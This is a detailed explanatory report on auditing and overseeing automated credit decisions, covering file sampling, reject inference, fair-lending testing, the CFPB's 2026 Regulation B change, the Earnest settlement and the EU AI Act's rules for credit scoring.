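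The lender can't tell from any of this how many wrongful refusals its appeals miss. To find out, it has to contact some of the people who didn't appeal. If the computer refuses 2,500 applicants a month and 125 of them appeal, 2,375 don't. The lender could pick 100 of those 2,375 at random, telephone them and check their documents for €15,000. If it found four provable mistakes, it would estimate that about 95 of the month's uncontested refusals were wrong. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 235.

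## What an audit of automated approvals can show

The lender's computer approves 6,000 people each month. If it approves some of them on wrong data, the lender may not notice until they stop paying, unless an auditor checks their files first. The lender would learn nothing about these approvals by telephoning refused applicants.

Auditors can do four quite different kinds of work.

| Audit | Question it answers | What auditors need | What it leaves open |
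|---|---|---|---|
| Re-performing files | Did the lender use correct data and follow its own rules? | Original documents and the rules in force that day | Whether the rules are any good |
| Analysing outcomes | Did borrowers default as often as the score predicted? | Repayment records, often years later | How refused applicants would have repaid |
| Comparing groups | Do applicants of different races, sexes or ages fare differently? | Each applicant's group, or an estimate of it | Why they fare differently |
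| Testing the controls | Do the lender's safeguards work in practice? | Logs, records of changes and test applications | Whether the safeguards are enough |

A lender can pass one of these audits and fail another. Suppose it automatically approves anyone who has held a savings account with it for ten years. An auditor who reapplies that rule to the files may find that every approved customer qualified, while an analyst who looks at repayment finds that one in five defaulted.

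### Re-performing a file

Suppose the hypothetical lender buys software that reads bank statements and counts every salary paid into an account. One applicant earns €1,700 a month and shares an account with his wife, so the computer records his income as €3,900. It estimates his default risk at 7% and approves him. Using only his own income, it would have estimated 14% and left the decision to an underwriter.

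The auditor starts with a list of the month's automated approvals and checks the number of entries against the number of such loans the lender paid out, because the list might omit some, such as increases to existing loans that go through a separate screen. She then has a computer pick files at random, so that the lending department can't steer her towards tidy ones.

For each file she needs the data, policy rules and model version that the computer used on the day, as well as the original documents. If she reruns the man's application with the recorded €3,900, the computer will approve him again and she will report no error. To find the error, she has to read the bank statement herself, notice the two names and enter €1,700.

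She then grades what she finds by its effect on the application. The wrong income is more serious than a misspelt employer's name because it changed how the lender treated the application. Before she reports the error, the lending department gets a chance to object. It might show that the man's wife was a co-borrower, in which case both salaries should count.

Suppose an auditor reads 300 files and finds three serious errors, two of them involving joint accounts. Two similar errors are reason enough to search for more. An analyst then checks every approval since the lender installed the software six months ago and finds 240 borrowers whose recorded income wrongly includes a partner's salary.

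The head of credit now sends applications with joint accounts to an underwriter until the supplier has corrected the software. She tests the correction on old applications before relying on it. The 240 borrowers already have their money, and the EU's consumer credit directive doesn't let the lender cancel their loans over its own mistake. The lender can contact them, check whether they can afford the payments and offer easier terms to those who can't.

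A computer can do part of this work for every loan by comparing all 6,000 approvals with the policy rules overnight and listing any that broke them. But it would find nothing wrong with the man's loan, because €3,900 satisfies every rule. The lender needs a sample only for the slower check, in which a person compares the recorded data with the documents.

### How many files to read

If 60 of the 6,000 approvals (1%) contain a process error, a random sample of *n* files has a chance of about 1 − 0.99ⁿ of including at least one of them. For 100 files the chance is 63%, so more than a third of audits that size would find no errors. For 300 files it is 95%.

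At €150 a file, reading 300 files costs €45,000, as much as the lender spends on all its referrals. Reading 100 files a month for three months would give the same 95% chance of finding a fault, at €15,000 a month. But if the fault began in January, the lender might not find it until the end of March, after 180 bad approvals.

If auditors find no errors in 300 files, the lender can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. That result is still consistent with up to 60 wrong approvals a month. The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error in the files they read. If they miss half, the bound doubles to about 2%, and the chance of finding any errors when the true rate is 1% falls to 78%. The planted mistakes used to test underwriters would be just as useful for testing auditors.

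Finding three errors in 300 files also leaves the error rate uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or from about 12 wrong approvals a month to about 175. The most useful finding in that case is the joint-account fault, which the lender can trace and count exactly.

Small groups are a bigger problem. If 5% of approved borrowers are self-employed, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if those 15 files contain no errors, the error rate among all self-employed borrowers could still be as high as 18%. Self-employed income is harder to document than a salary, so errors are more likely in this group, but the sample provides little evidence about it.

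A stratified sample solves this by drawing a set number of files from each group. With 59 error-free files from self-employed borrowers, the upper bound drops to 5%, and the extra 44 files cost €6,600. The lender then has to weight the results when it calculates an overall rate. Suppose auditors find errors in six of the 59 files and in one of the 285 others. Pooling all 344 files gives an error rate of 2%, but the self-employed are only 5% of borrowers, so the best estimate for all approvals is about 0.8%.

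A risk-targeted sample consists of files that look likely to be wrong, such as loans on which the borrower missed the first payment. Auditors might find 12 errors in 100 such files, many more than in a random sample of the same size. But they couldn't conclude that 12% of all approvals are wrong, and they would find only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to look for. For example, nobody suspected the problem with joint accounts until auditors found it in the random sample.

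### Fannie Mae's sampling rules

Fannie Mae's current rules, *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (1 April 2026), require American lenders that sell it mortgages to combine these methods. A lender must select completed loans for review at least once a month. It must finish the whole cycle, including any rebuttal of the findings, within 90 days from the month in which it paid out or acquired the loan.

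The lender can review a random 10% of its monthly loans or draw a statistical sample with a confidence level of 95% and a precision of 2% over six months. In both cases, reviewers must go through the full file. The lender must also take separate samples of the loans it made and the loans it acquired, a simple form of stratification.

The better method depends on the lender's size. A lender with 6,000 loans a month would read 600 files under the 10% method. If it expected defects in about 5% of files, a statistical sample would need about 76 a month. A lender with 100 loans a month would read ten files under the 10% method and about 43 under the statistical method. The small lender will probably choose the 10% method, and after six months it will know its defect rate only to within about five percentage points. Fannie Mae's *Quality Insider* (2021) says the choice matters for getting reliable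 results and using reviewers efficiently.

Risk-targeted samples supplement the random sample. Fannie Mae wants lenders to target areas where errors are more likely and loans with a high risk of fraud, including those that default early. According to a summary of rule changes by Fannie Mae (2025), these samples must focus on elevated risks that the random sample has identified. The random sample therefore helps determine what to target, as it did with the joint accounts.

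According to Fannie Mae's *QC Self-Assessment Worksheet*, the lender's managers must also set a target rate for at least the most serious defects in the random sample and review that target every year. The most serious defects include those that make a loan ineligible for sale to Fannie Mae. Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* requires each lender to set out how it keeps its quality control reviews independent and unbiased. Fannie Mae doesn't rely entirely on lenders' findings. In its rules, Fannie Mae (2019) describes drawing its own random sample of newly delivered loans and making additional targeted checks.

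These demanding rules exist mainly to protect the buyer of the loans. Samples of completed loans can't include anyone the lender refused, so a lender could meet its target every month while a faulty income rule turned away hundreds of good applicants. To find that fault, auditors would have to re-perform a sample of refusals in the same way.

### When the defaults come in

Even perfect files don't show whether the score works. Only the borrowers' defaults can show that, and they appear slowly.

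Suppose 4% of the 6,000 automatically approved borrowers eventually default, but only a tenth of those defaults happen in the first three months. The lender expects 24 early defaults, and chance alone could produce between about 15 and 34. If a fault raises the eventual default rate to 6%, the expected number of early defaults rises to about 36, which is barely outside that range. The computer has approved another 18,000 loans by the time the lender sees the figure.

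The total can also hide a fault. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, suggests calculating the delinquency rate for each range of scores. The advice is for lenders whose scores use age as a factor, who have to revalidate them periodically, but the table shows why any lender should do it.

| Estimated default risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
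|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 2,400 | 36 | 75 |
| 3% to 5% | 2,100 | 84 | 85 |
| 5% to 10% | 1,500 | 120 | 80 |
| All automated approvals | 6,000 | 240 | 240 |

Total defaults match the forecast, but the score has become much worse at telling safe borrowers from risky ones. The borrowers it rated safest defaulted twice as often as expected, and the riskiest approved group defaulted a third less often than expected. If the score overstates risk for people with a predicted default rate of 8%, it may also overstate it for some at 30%, whom the lender refuses. The lender can't check this from repayment records, because those people never received a loan.

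### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

This is the problem of selective labels. Repayment is the label that would show whether the lender's decision was right, and the decision determines who gets a label. Collecting data on more loans doesn't solve this. After ten years, the lender would have repayment records for 720,000 automated approvals but none for the people its computer refused, except the few who won an appeal.

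Methods for filling this gap are called reject inference. The simplest is to assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same score. In the referral band, that would be true only if underwriters approved applicants at random, but their job is to select the safer ones. Above 25%, the lender has hardly any approved applicants to compare with, so it has to assume that the trend among safer borrowers continues among riskier ones.

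The lender could also ask a credit bureau what happened to the applicants it refused, but their record with other lenders may understate the risk it would have taken. Those lenders may have picked the best applicants or offered smaller loans. Suppose the lender refused 1,000 applicants with an estimated default risk of 35%, and 400 of them borrowed elsewhere. Even if only 20% of the 400 defaulted, the estimate could still be right for the whole group. If the other 600 would have defaulted at a rate of 45%, the overall rate would be 35%.

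Lending to a random sample of refused applicants would let the lender measure their default rate instead of guessing it, but the lender would lose money. If each applicant had a 35% risk of default, it would lose an average of €790 per loan, or €39,500 on 50 loans. Those 50 loans would show the default rate only to within about 13 percentage points. Estimating it to within five points would take about 350 loans and cost about €276,500.

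Fifty loans might still show that a score is badly wrong. If only four of the 50 defaulted, the lender would have good reason to rebuild the score. If 17 or 18 defaulted, the true default rate could be anywhere from 22% to 48%. That whole range is well above the break-even rate of about 12%, so the lender would keep its cut-off, but the borrowers who defaulted would have debts and damaged credit records because of the experiment.

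It is doubtful whether Article 18(6) of the EU's consumer credit directive would allow the experiment, because the lender's assessment must indicate that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The lender could argue that someone with a 65% chance of repaying is likely to repay, since the article sets no percentage. But these applicants are too risky under the lender's own cut-off, and the lender would be choosing among them by lottery. A supervisor could fairly object that a 35% chance of default is too high for a borrower to count as likely to repay.

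The lender could more easily justify random approvals in its referral band. Approving 50 applicants who each have an 85% chance of repaying would cost only about €5,500. The lender would learn whether its underwriters refuse too many people, but it would learn nothing about the applicants whom the computer refuses outright.

### Comparing groups

An audit for discrimination can look for disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It can also look for disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that excludes one group more than others without a sufficient business reason.

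Suppose 8,000 of the hypothetical lender's 10,000 applicants belong to the ethnic majority and 2,000 to a minority. The computer approves 5,000 of the majority applicants (62.5%) and 1,000 of the minority applicants (50%). The gap of 12.5 percentage points doesn't prove discrimination, because minority applicants may have lower incomes or larger debts. An analyst would normally then compare applicants with similar finances, as Bhutta and colleagues did with American mortgages.

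Adjusting for differences between applicants can hide the fault an analyst is looking for. Suppose a rule rejects anyone who has moved house in the past six months. If minority applicants rent more often and so move more often, the rule will exclude more of them. An analyst who compares only recent movers will find no gap in approval rates, because the rule rejects them all. She needs both the raw gap and the adjusted one, and a good reason for each factor she adjusts for.

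Repayment provides another test. If the lender holds both groups to the same standard, the borrowers it only just approves should default at about the same rate in each group. Suppose that, just below the 10% cut-off, 9% of majority borrowers default and 6% of minority borrowers do. The score then overstates the risk of minority applicants, and the lender is probably refusing some who are as safe as majority borrowers it accepts. Selective labels don't prevent this comparison, because it uses only approved loans, but it needs many of them. With 300 majority and 75 minority loans near the cut-off each month, a three-point difference in one month could easily be chance, but the same difference over a year is unlikely to be.

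Many lenders don't know their applicants' race. Analysts can estimate it from details such as surname and address, but errors in the estimates tend to shrink the measured gap. If the estimates put 400 people from each group in the wrong one, the 12.5-point gap will look like about 9.4 points. The estimates can show that a large gap exists, but they are too rough to determine whether the lender wronged a particular applicant.

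### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a gap can search for another model that predicts default about as well and excludes fewer minority applicants. Such models often exist, because many combinations of data can produce nearly the same overall accuracy while ranking applicants differently.

An analyst might build 200 versions of the score, each leaving out some data or weighting it differently. Suppose the current version earns €1.6 million a month on automated approvals, while one that ignores how long applicants have lived at their address earns €1.59 million and narrows the racial gap from 12.5 points to 9. The lender then has to decide whether the smaller gap is worth €10,000 a month. The analyst uses race only to compare the results, and neither version uses it to score applicants.

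The best of 200 versions will have scored highest partly by luck, so whoever picks it should test it on applications not used in the search. She should also check whom the change harms. If the new version approves more minority applicants because it can no longer identify the risky ones, some of those applicants will end up with debts they can't repay.

### Disparate impact and Regulation B

Until July 2026, American lenders had a stronger legal reason to make this search. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and from 1977 its regulations recognised an "effects test". Under this test, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its practice had a discriminatory effect that it couldn't justify.

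The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA doesn't provide for such a test. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that ground.

Under the new wording, the house-move rule is lawful if the lender adopted it to reduce losses, however many minority applicants it excludes, but unlawful if a manager adopted it to keep them out. An auditor who checks compliance with ECOA alone would therefore look less at approval rates and more at the emails and minutes that show why the lender adopted the rule.

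The legal dispute is over whether ECOA's wording allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB says that phrase doesn't refer to consequences. Opponents reply that the Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which doesn't mention consequences either. The CFPB answers that this section can rely on the reference to consequences elsewhere in the Fair Housing Act, and that ECOA contains no such reference.

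Opponents of the CFPB's proposal have better evidence of what Congress meant. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives more weight to the text Congress passed. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

The policy arguments are also unsettled. The CFPB fears that liability for effects pushes lenders to consider race when they design their rules, and discourages them from trying new ones. A search for less discriminatory models does use race at the design stage, even though the finished score doesn't. One industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. That is true of clearly profitable applicants, but the hypothetical lender gains nothing by approving applicants at its break-even point. If its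 rules exclude mostly minority applicants at that point, it has no financial incentive to change them.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May, together with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the CFPB and its acting director as defendants. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), BLDS does statistical analysis for clients that include banks, and SolasAI develops software. Both companies may have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test for unequal effects.

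The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while she considers the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. In November the CFPB asked the judge to uphold the rule, arguing that the challenge is largely a disagreement about policy (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*).

The civil rights organisation National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers for the plaintiffs, describes the case. The plaintiffs also dispute the acting director's authority to issue the rule, according to *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (Legal 500, 2026). The rule remains in force while both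 cases continue.

The CFPB had already closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). But lenders would be unwise to stop comparing groups. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Partly for that reason, some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race for their own checks.

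### Massachusetts and Earnest

A state attorney general can also demand audits. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, as announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

One allegation concerned Earnest's score for people refinancing student loans. The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, states that until September 2017 the score included the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. An applicant with a perfect record could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in both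 approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement doesn't state how large the difference was.

Another allegation was that, until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). The system applied this rule before assessing whether applicants could repay, so no test of the score would have revealed it.

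The state also criticised the human decisions. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, according to the state, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018. Earnest had no written policy for making exceptions and no practice of recording them. It then designed the model for a later product partly to replicate its past refinancing decisions. A model built this way can repeat old biases, and an auditor who checks only whether it agrees with past decisions will rate it highly despite them.

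Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and automatic refusal rules every year for compliance with fair lending law. Events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee can trigger further tests. Earnest must also list every model and rule with the dates it was in use. It must document each underwriting decision and keep the record for at least four years after acting on the application. Its data on each application must include the model's inputs, the model's prediction and whether the borrower defaulted. Those records would let an auditor find everyone a faulty rule had affected.

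Unlike the federal guidance SR 26-2, the settlement covers simple refusal rules as thoroughly as statistical models. One weakness is that Earnest may review its own compliance instead of hiring an outside reviewer, although it must report the results to the attorney general and provide the underlying data on request.

Massachusetts argued that using the college default rate violated ECOA and was also unfair under the state's own consumer protection law. The ECOA argument would be much harder to make since the change to Regulation B. The state-law argument doesn't depend on the federal effects test in the same way, so a lender that operates in several states may still have to meet the stricter standard.

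### Testing the controls

Earnest's written policies required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received a certificate. An auditor would have found the problem quickly by asking to see the last five certificates, but might have missed it by reading only the policy.

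Refusal notices need the same kind of test. Earnest's employees chose the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out factors the model used, such as the college default rate. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, they picked another. An auditor can take 50 refusals, work out which rule or factor decided each one, and compare it with the reason given in the applicant's letter.

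At the hypothetical lender, the auditor could run invented applications through a copy of the system. It should refuse a 17-year-old, and it should send an application with a fraud warning to an underwriter even if the estimated risk is 3%. She could also list all the month's approvals with a fraud warning and check that an underwriter saw each one. She wouldn't need to sample, because the computer can search all 6,000 approvals in seconds.

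Changes to the rules deserve particular attention. The auditor can compare the cut-off in the live system with the last one the head of credit authorised. If the system approves applicants up to 11% and the authorised limit is 10%, somebody changed the cut-off without permission or made a mistake, and every approval between the two figures was a process error.

She should also retest faults that the lender has supposedly fixed. A year after the joint-account error, she can submit an invented application with two salaries on one bank statement. If the supplier's latest update has brought the fault back, the computer will add the two salaries together again.

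## Why oversight differs by product, purpose and sector

Lenders have good reason to check a mortgage application differently from a €90 purchase of shoes in instalments. Counting a wife's salary as her husband's does little harm if he is buying the shoes, but if he is buying a house, it can leave him with 25 years of payments he can't afford. The law also separates credit by product and purpose, though not always sensibly.

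### Six properties of a credit decision

The right amount of oversight depends on how badly a mistake would hurt the applicant, how many people it would affect, whether anyone would notice it, and whether anyone could undo it. It also depends on how good the data are and whether the applicant has alternatives.

The harm a wrong credit decision could cause limits how much it is reasonable to spend on checking it. A half-day review at €150 can cost more than a pair of shoes bought on credit, but it is only 0.05% of a €300,000 mortgage.

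How easily a credit decision can be reversed affects when someone should check it. An appeal can repair most of the damage when a lender wrongly refuses a credit card, but a mortgage is harder to undo, so someone should check the application before the borrower signs.

If a decision rule affects many people, testing the rule does more good than reading individual files. A fault in a system that handles 200,000 checkout purchases a month can harm thousands of shoppers before one of them complains. A bank that makes only 40 corporate loans a year can't learn much from its default figures, so it has to read the files. If it expects 1% of the loans to default within a year and the true rate is 2%, there is still a 45% chance that none will default.

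Data quality affects both the chance of a mistake and how much a reviewer can add. A reviewer can add little to the file of a salaried applicant with verified payslips, but may learn a lot by talking to the owner of a business with six months of accounts.

Appeals work only for mistakes that the customer can see and wants to correct. She will notice if her card stops working at the till, but an auditor has to look for a credit limit that is too high.

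A refusal does less harm if another lender may approve the loan. Someone in arrears has no such alternative, because she can't choose her debt collector.

### Seven credit decisions compared

The table applies these six properties to seven kinds of decision. "Law" means at least one jurisdiction requires the check. "Practice" means some lenders do it, or the companies and agencies that buy or insure their loans ask for it. "Inference" means the check follows from the properties, with no rule or established practice behind it here.

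| Decision | Automation | Review before the decision takes effect | Appeal | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment credit at checkout | Nearly all decisions (inference) | Contradictory data or signs of vulnerability (inference) | Human review on request where the EU's consumer credit directive covers the loan (law) | Arrears among people with several plans (inference) |
| Credit-card limits | Small changes (inference) | Large increases, and cuts for customers in difficulty (inference) | Quick recheck of a cut (inference) | Arrears after increases, complaints after cuts (inference) |
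| Mortgages | Clear approvals only (practice) | An underwriter assesses doubtful cases (practice) | Fast enough to save the purchase (inference) | Monthly sample of completed loans (practice) and of refusals (inference) |
| Small-business loans | Clear cases for small sums (inference) | Someone who can question the owner (practice) | A separate team at the bank (practice in Britain), then an outside reviewer (law in Ireland) | Sample of refusals that nobody appealed (practice) |
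| Corporate loans | Preparing accounts and drafting papers (practice) | A credit committee decides (practice) | Negotiation or another bank (inference) | Whole credit files, including what software contributed (inference) |
| Fraud checks | Pausing an application, not refusing it (inference) | A person checks each flag promptly (inference) | A chance to prove identity or documents (inference) | False flags, and loans with no repayments at all (inference) |
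| Debt collection | Reminders and standard payment plans (inference) | Before court action or repossession (inference) | Data correction and human review (law in Colorado from January 2027) | Debts already paid or pursued against the wrong person (inference) |

Checkout credit is poorly suited to individual review. If a lender earns €3 per purchase, a €30 review uses up the profit from ten purchases. The main risk is that small debts add up. A shopper with eight €90 plans from eight lenders owes €720, but if none reports to a credit bureau, each lender sees only its own €90. An underwriter reviewing her ninth application would have no more information than the automated system. Shared data would help the shopper, as would an audit of how often people with several plans fall behind.

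A lender can reverse a mistaken change to a card limit the same day, but a credit bureau may already have recorded the wrong limit. Suppose a customer owes €2,000 on a card with a €5,000 limit, and the lender wrongly cuts the limit to €2,500. The share of her limit in use rises from 40% to 80%, which may lower her score with other lenders. The lender should correct the bureau's record as well as the limit.

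Business lending covers very different borrowers. A café owner may have one bank and no finance director, so she needs a reviewer who will ask questions and an appeal she can use without a lawyer. An airline has advisers and several banks competing for its business. Its lenders risk large sums on each loan, so they already have a reason to review each one closely.

Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes how the role of human judgment can shrink even in corporate lending. A bank buys software that copies a company's accounts into a standard format. Later the software starts to flag when the company is close to breaching its loan terms, and then it drafts part of the paper that the credit committee reads. Risk ratings begin to follow the software's output, although nobody has validated it for that purpose or changed the credit policy. The committee still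 votes on every loan, but it relies on a file that software has largely prepared.

Such warnings also create dated evidence that the bank could have known about a problem. If it receives 500 a month but has staff to read only 100, the record will show 400 warnings each month that nobody followed up.

Debt collection happens after approval, so lenders can easily leave it out of a plan for overseeing credit decisions. A collector may pursue someone who shares the debtor's name, or someone who has already paid. National Law Review reports that people in Colorado who suffer an adverse outcome will be able to ask for the personal data behind it and have errors corrected. This is particularly useful for old debts, whose records may have passed through several companies.

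### What the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk credit

The EU's 2024 AI Act bases most of its duties on a system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness or establish the credit score of individuals rather than companies. Lenders may use such systems, but both they and the developers take on extra duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, set out how the Commission interprets this entry. According to Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

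Under the draft, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, even if a lender has an employee confirm every refusal. This avoids the problem with Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Act does exempt some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and credit scoring almost always does.

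The draft limits the entry to credit that counts as an essential service. This includes ordinary loans, mortgages and increases in card limits, but not premium credit cards, travel loans or credit for trading securities. To keep a system outside the entry, its developer has to show that it is only for non-essential credit. A system that scores all kinds of personal loans is therefore high-risk, even if many borrowers spend the money on holidays.

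This boundary makes much more sense for refusals than for approvals. If a lender approves a €5,000 loan that the borrower can't repay, she is in the same trouble whether she spent it on a holiday or a boiler.

The treatment of pricing is also odd. The entry covers a system that both assesses credit and sets interest rates, but not one that only sets rates, even if it uses data from a credit assessment. Yet a rate of 29% instead of 9% adds about €1,800 to the cost of a €5,000 loan over three years, which will force some applicants to turn the loan down. The draft tells developers to treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, so a lender can't safely escape the Act by splitting its software in two. It is less clear how that principle fits with the exclusion for pricing.

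### Company loans and other exclusions

The entry does not cover systems that assess only companies. Under the draft, it also does not cover the assessment of an owner who personally backs her company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. But she may lose her savings if the company fails, and based on the severity of harm alone, she needs as much protection as a consumer.

The draft counts sole traders as natural persons, but in one example it excludes a score for the owner of an unincorporated business from the entry if the score uses only business data. A plumber who trades under his own name usually owes his business debts personally, even if the lender used only business data.

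Whether an estimate falls under the entry also depends on how it is used. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that systems for calculating the risk weights of a bank's loan portfolio are typically outside the entry, provided that the bank doesn't also use them to assess borrowers. If a model estimates a woman's default risk at 8%, that figure has a tiny effect on the capital the bank must hold, but it determines whether she gets a loan when the bank uses it to assess her application.

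Systems used only to monitor existing loans for the bank's own risk management, to value collateral or to handle complaints are also out of scope. The exclusion for collateral is generous, because a valuation that is €40,000 too low can stop a mortgage just as a bad score can.

Finally, the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Under the draft, the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, but it still applies if the lender then uses the system's output in the credit assessment. The exception doesn't cover checks against money laundering, but these are normally outside the entry anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness.

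### What Articles 14, 26, 27 and 86 require

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the duties after the July changes. These duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, so a lender that builds its own credit-scoring system for its own use is both.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to watch for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

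None of this requires a lender to have a person consider each application. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the same article requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's legislators could therefore have required case-by-case review for credit too, but chose not to.

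Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must monitor the system and, so far as it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the authorities and suspend the system's use.

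If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank satisfies the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. It also keeps the system's logs with the records that financial law requires. Other deployers must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be too short to audit credit decisions, because many borrowers default later, when the lender could no longer trace what had gone wrong.

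Article 27 requires a deployer to assess how a credit-scoring system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The hypothetical lender would have to describe its process, the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, its human oversight, and what it will do if those harms occur, including how it handles complaints. A careful assessment would cover the effects on people paid weekly or on parental leave. The lender would have to send the results to the supervisory authority, but Article 27 doesn't require it to publish them. Since July, the lender has been able to reuse relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment.

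Article 86 can entitle an applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision she considers harmful to her, according to the Polish news site Dziennik.pl. Telling her that she didn't meet "internal criteria" may not be enough. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision, so she still needs the consumer credit directive or the GDPR to have the lender reconsider.

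### Making human oversight work

The words "competence, training and authority" leave the lender to decide much of what is required. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a more concrete checklist for those institutions. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the checklist covers training with realistic scenarios, records of decisions, investigations after failures, and the authority to suspend a system.

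DLA Piper also warns that reviewers may come to agree with a system by default if they have to justify disagreeing with it more fully than agreeing. The combined design set out earlier has this flaw, since an underwriter must give a reason only for an override. The hypothetical lender could fix it by asking for one short reason either way. An underwriter who follows the score would have to write, for example, "income matches payslip and bank statement", which she can't honestly do without opening both documents.

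### The delay to December 2027

An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Steptoe, 2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, reports that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

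Until then, the GDPR, consumer credit law and discrimination law still limit how lenders can automate. They include the most useful right for a refused applicant, which is to have a person review the decision. Because of the delay, applicants mostly lose protections they would never see, such as better testing and records.

According to the European Commission's draft, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission gives that date as 2 August 2026 but acknowledges the plan to postpone the high-risk rules. The exemption for older systems could give a bank a reason to keep an outdated score instead of replacing it with a better one. Under the draft, however, public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they leave their systems unchanged.

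### Whether a simple scorecard is an AI system

All these duties apply only if the score is an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

Many credit scores use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI. It adds up weighted facts about the applicant,

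*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

and turns the total into an estimated default risk, *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each *x* is a fact, such as her years in her current job, and each *b* is a weight that an analyst estimated from past loans. If *z* is −2.44, the estimated risk is about 8%. The method learns from data when the analyst sets the weights. After that the computer repeats the same sum until somebody changes them.

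Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that European Commission departments disagreed over whether logistic regression counts as AI, which delayed the guidelines on the definition. A day later, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the published text excluded systems based on logistic regression. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025 as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025).

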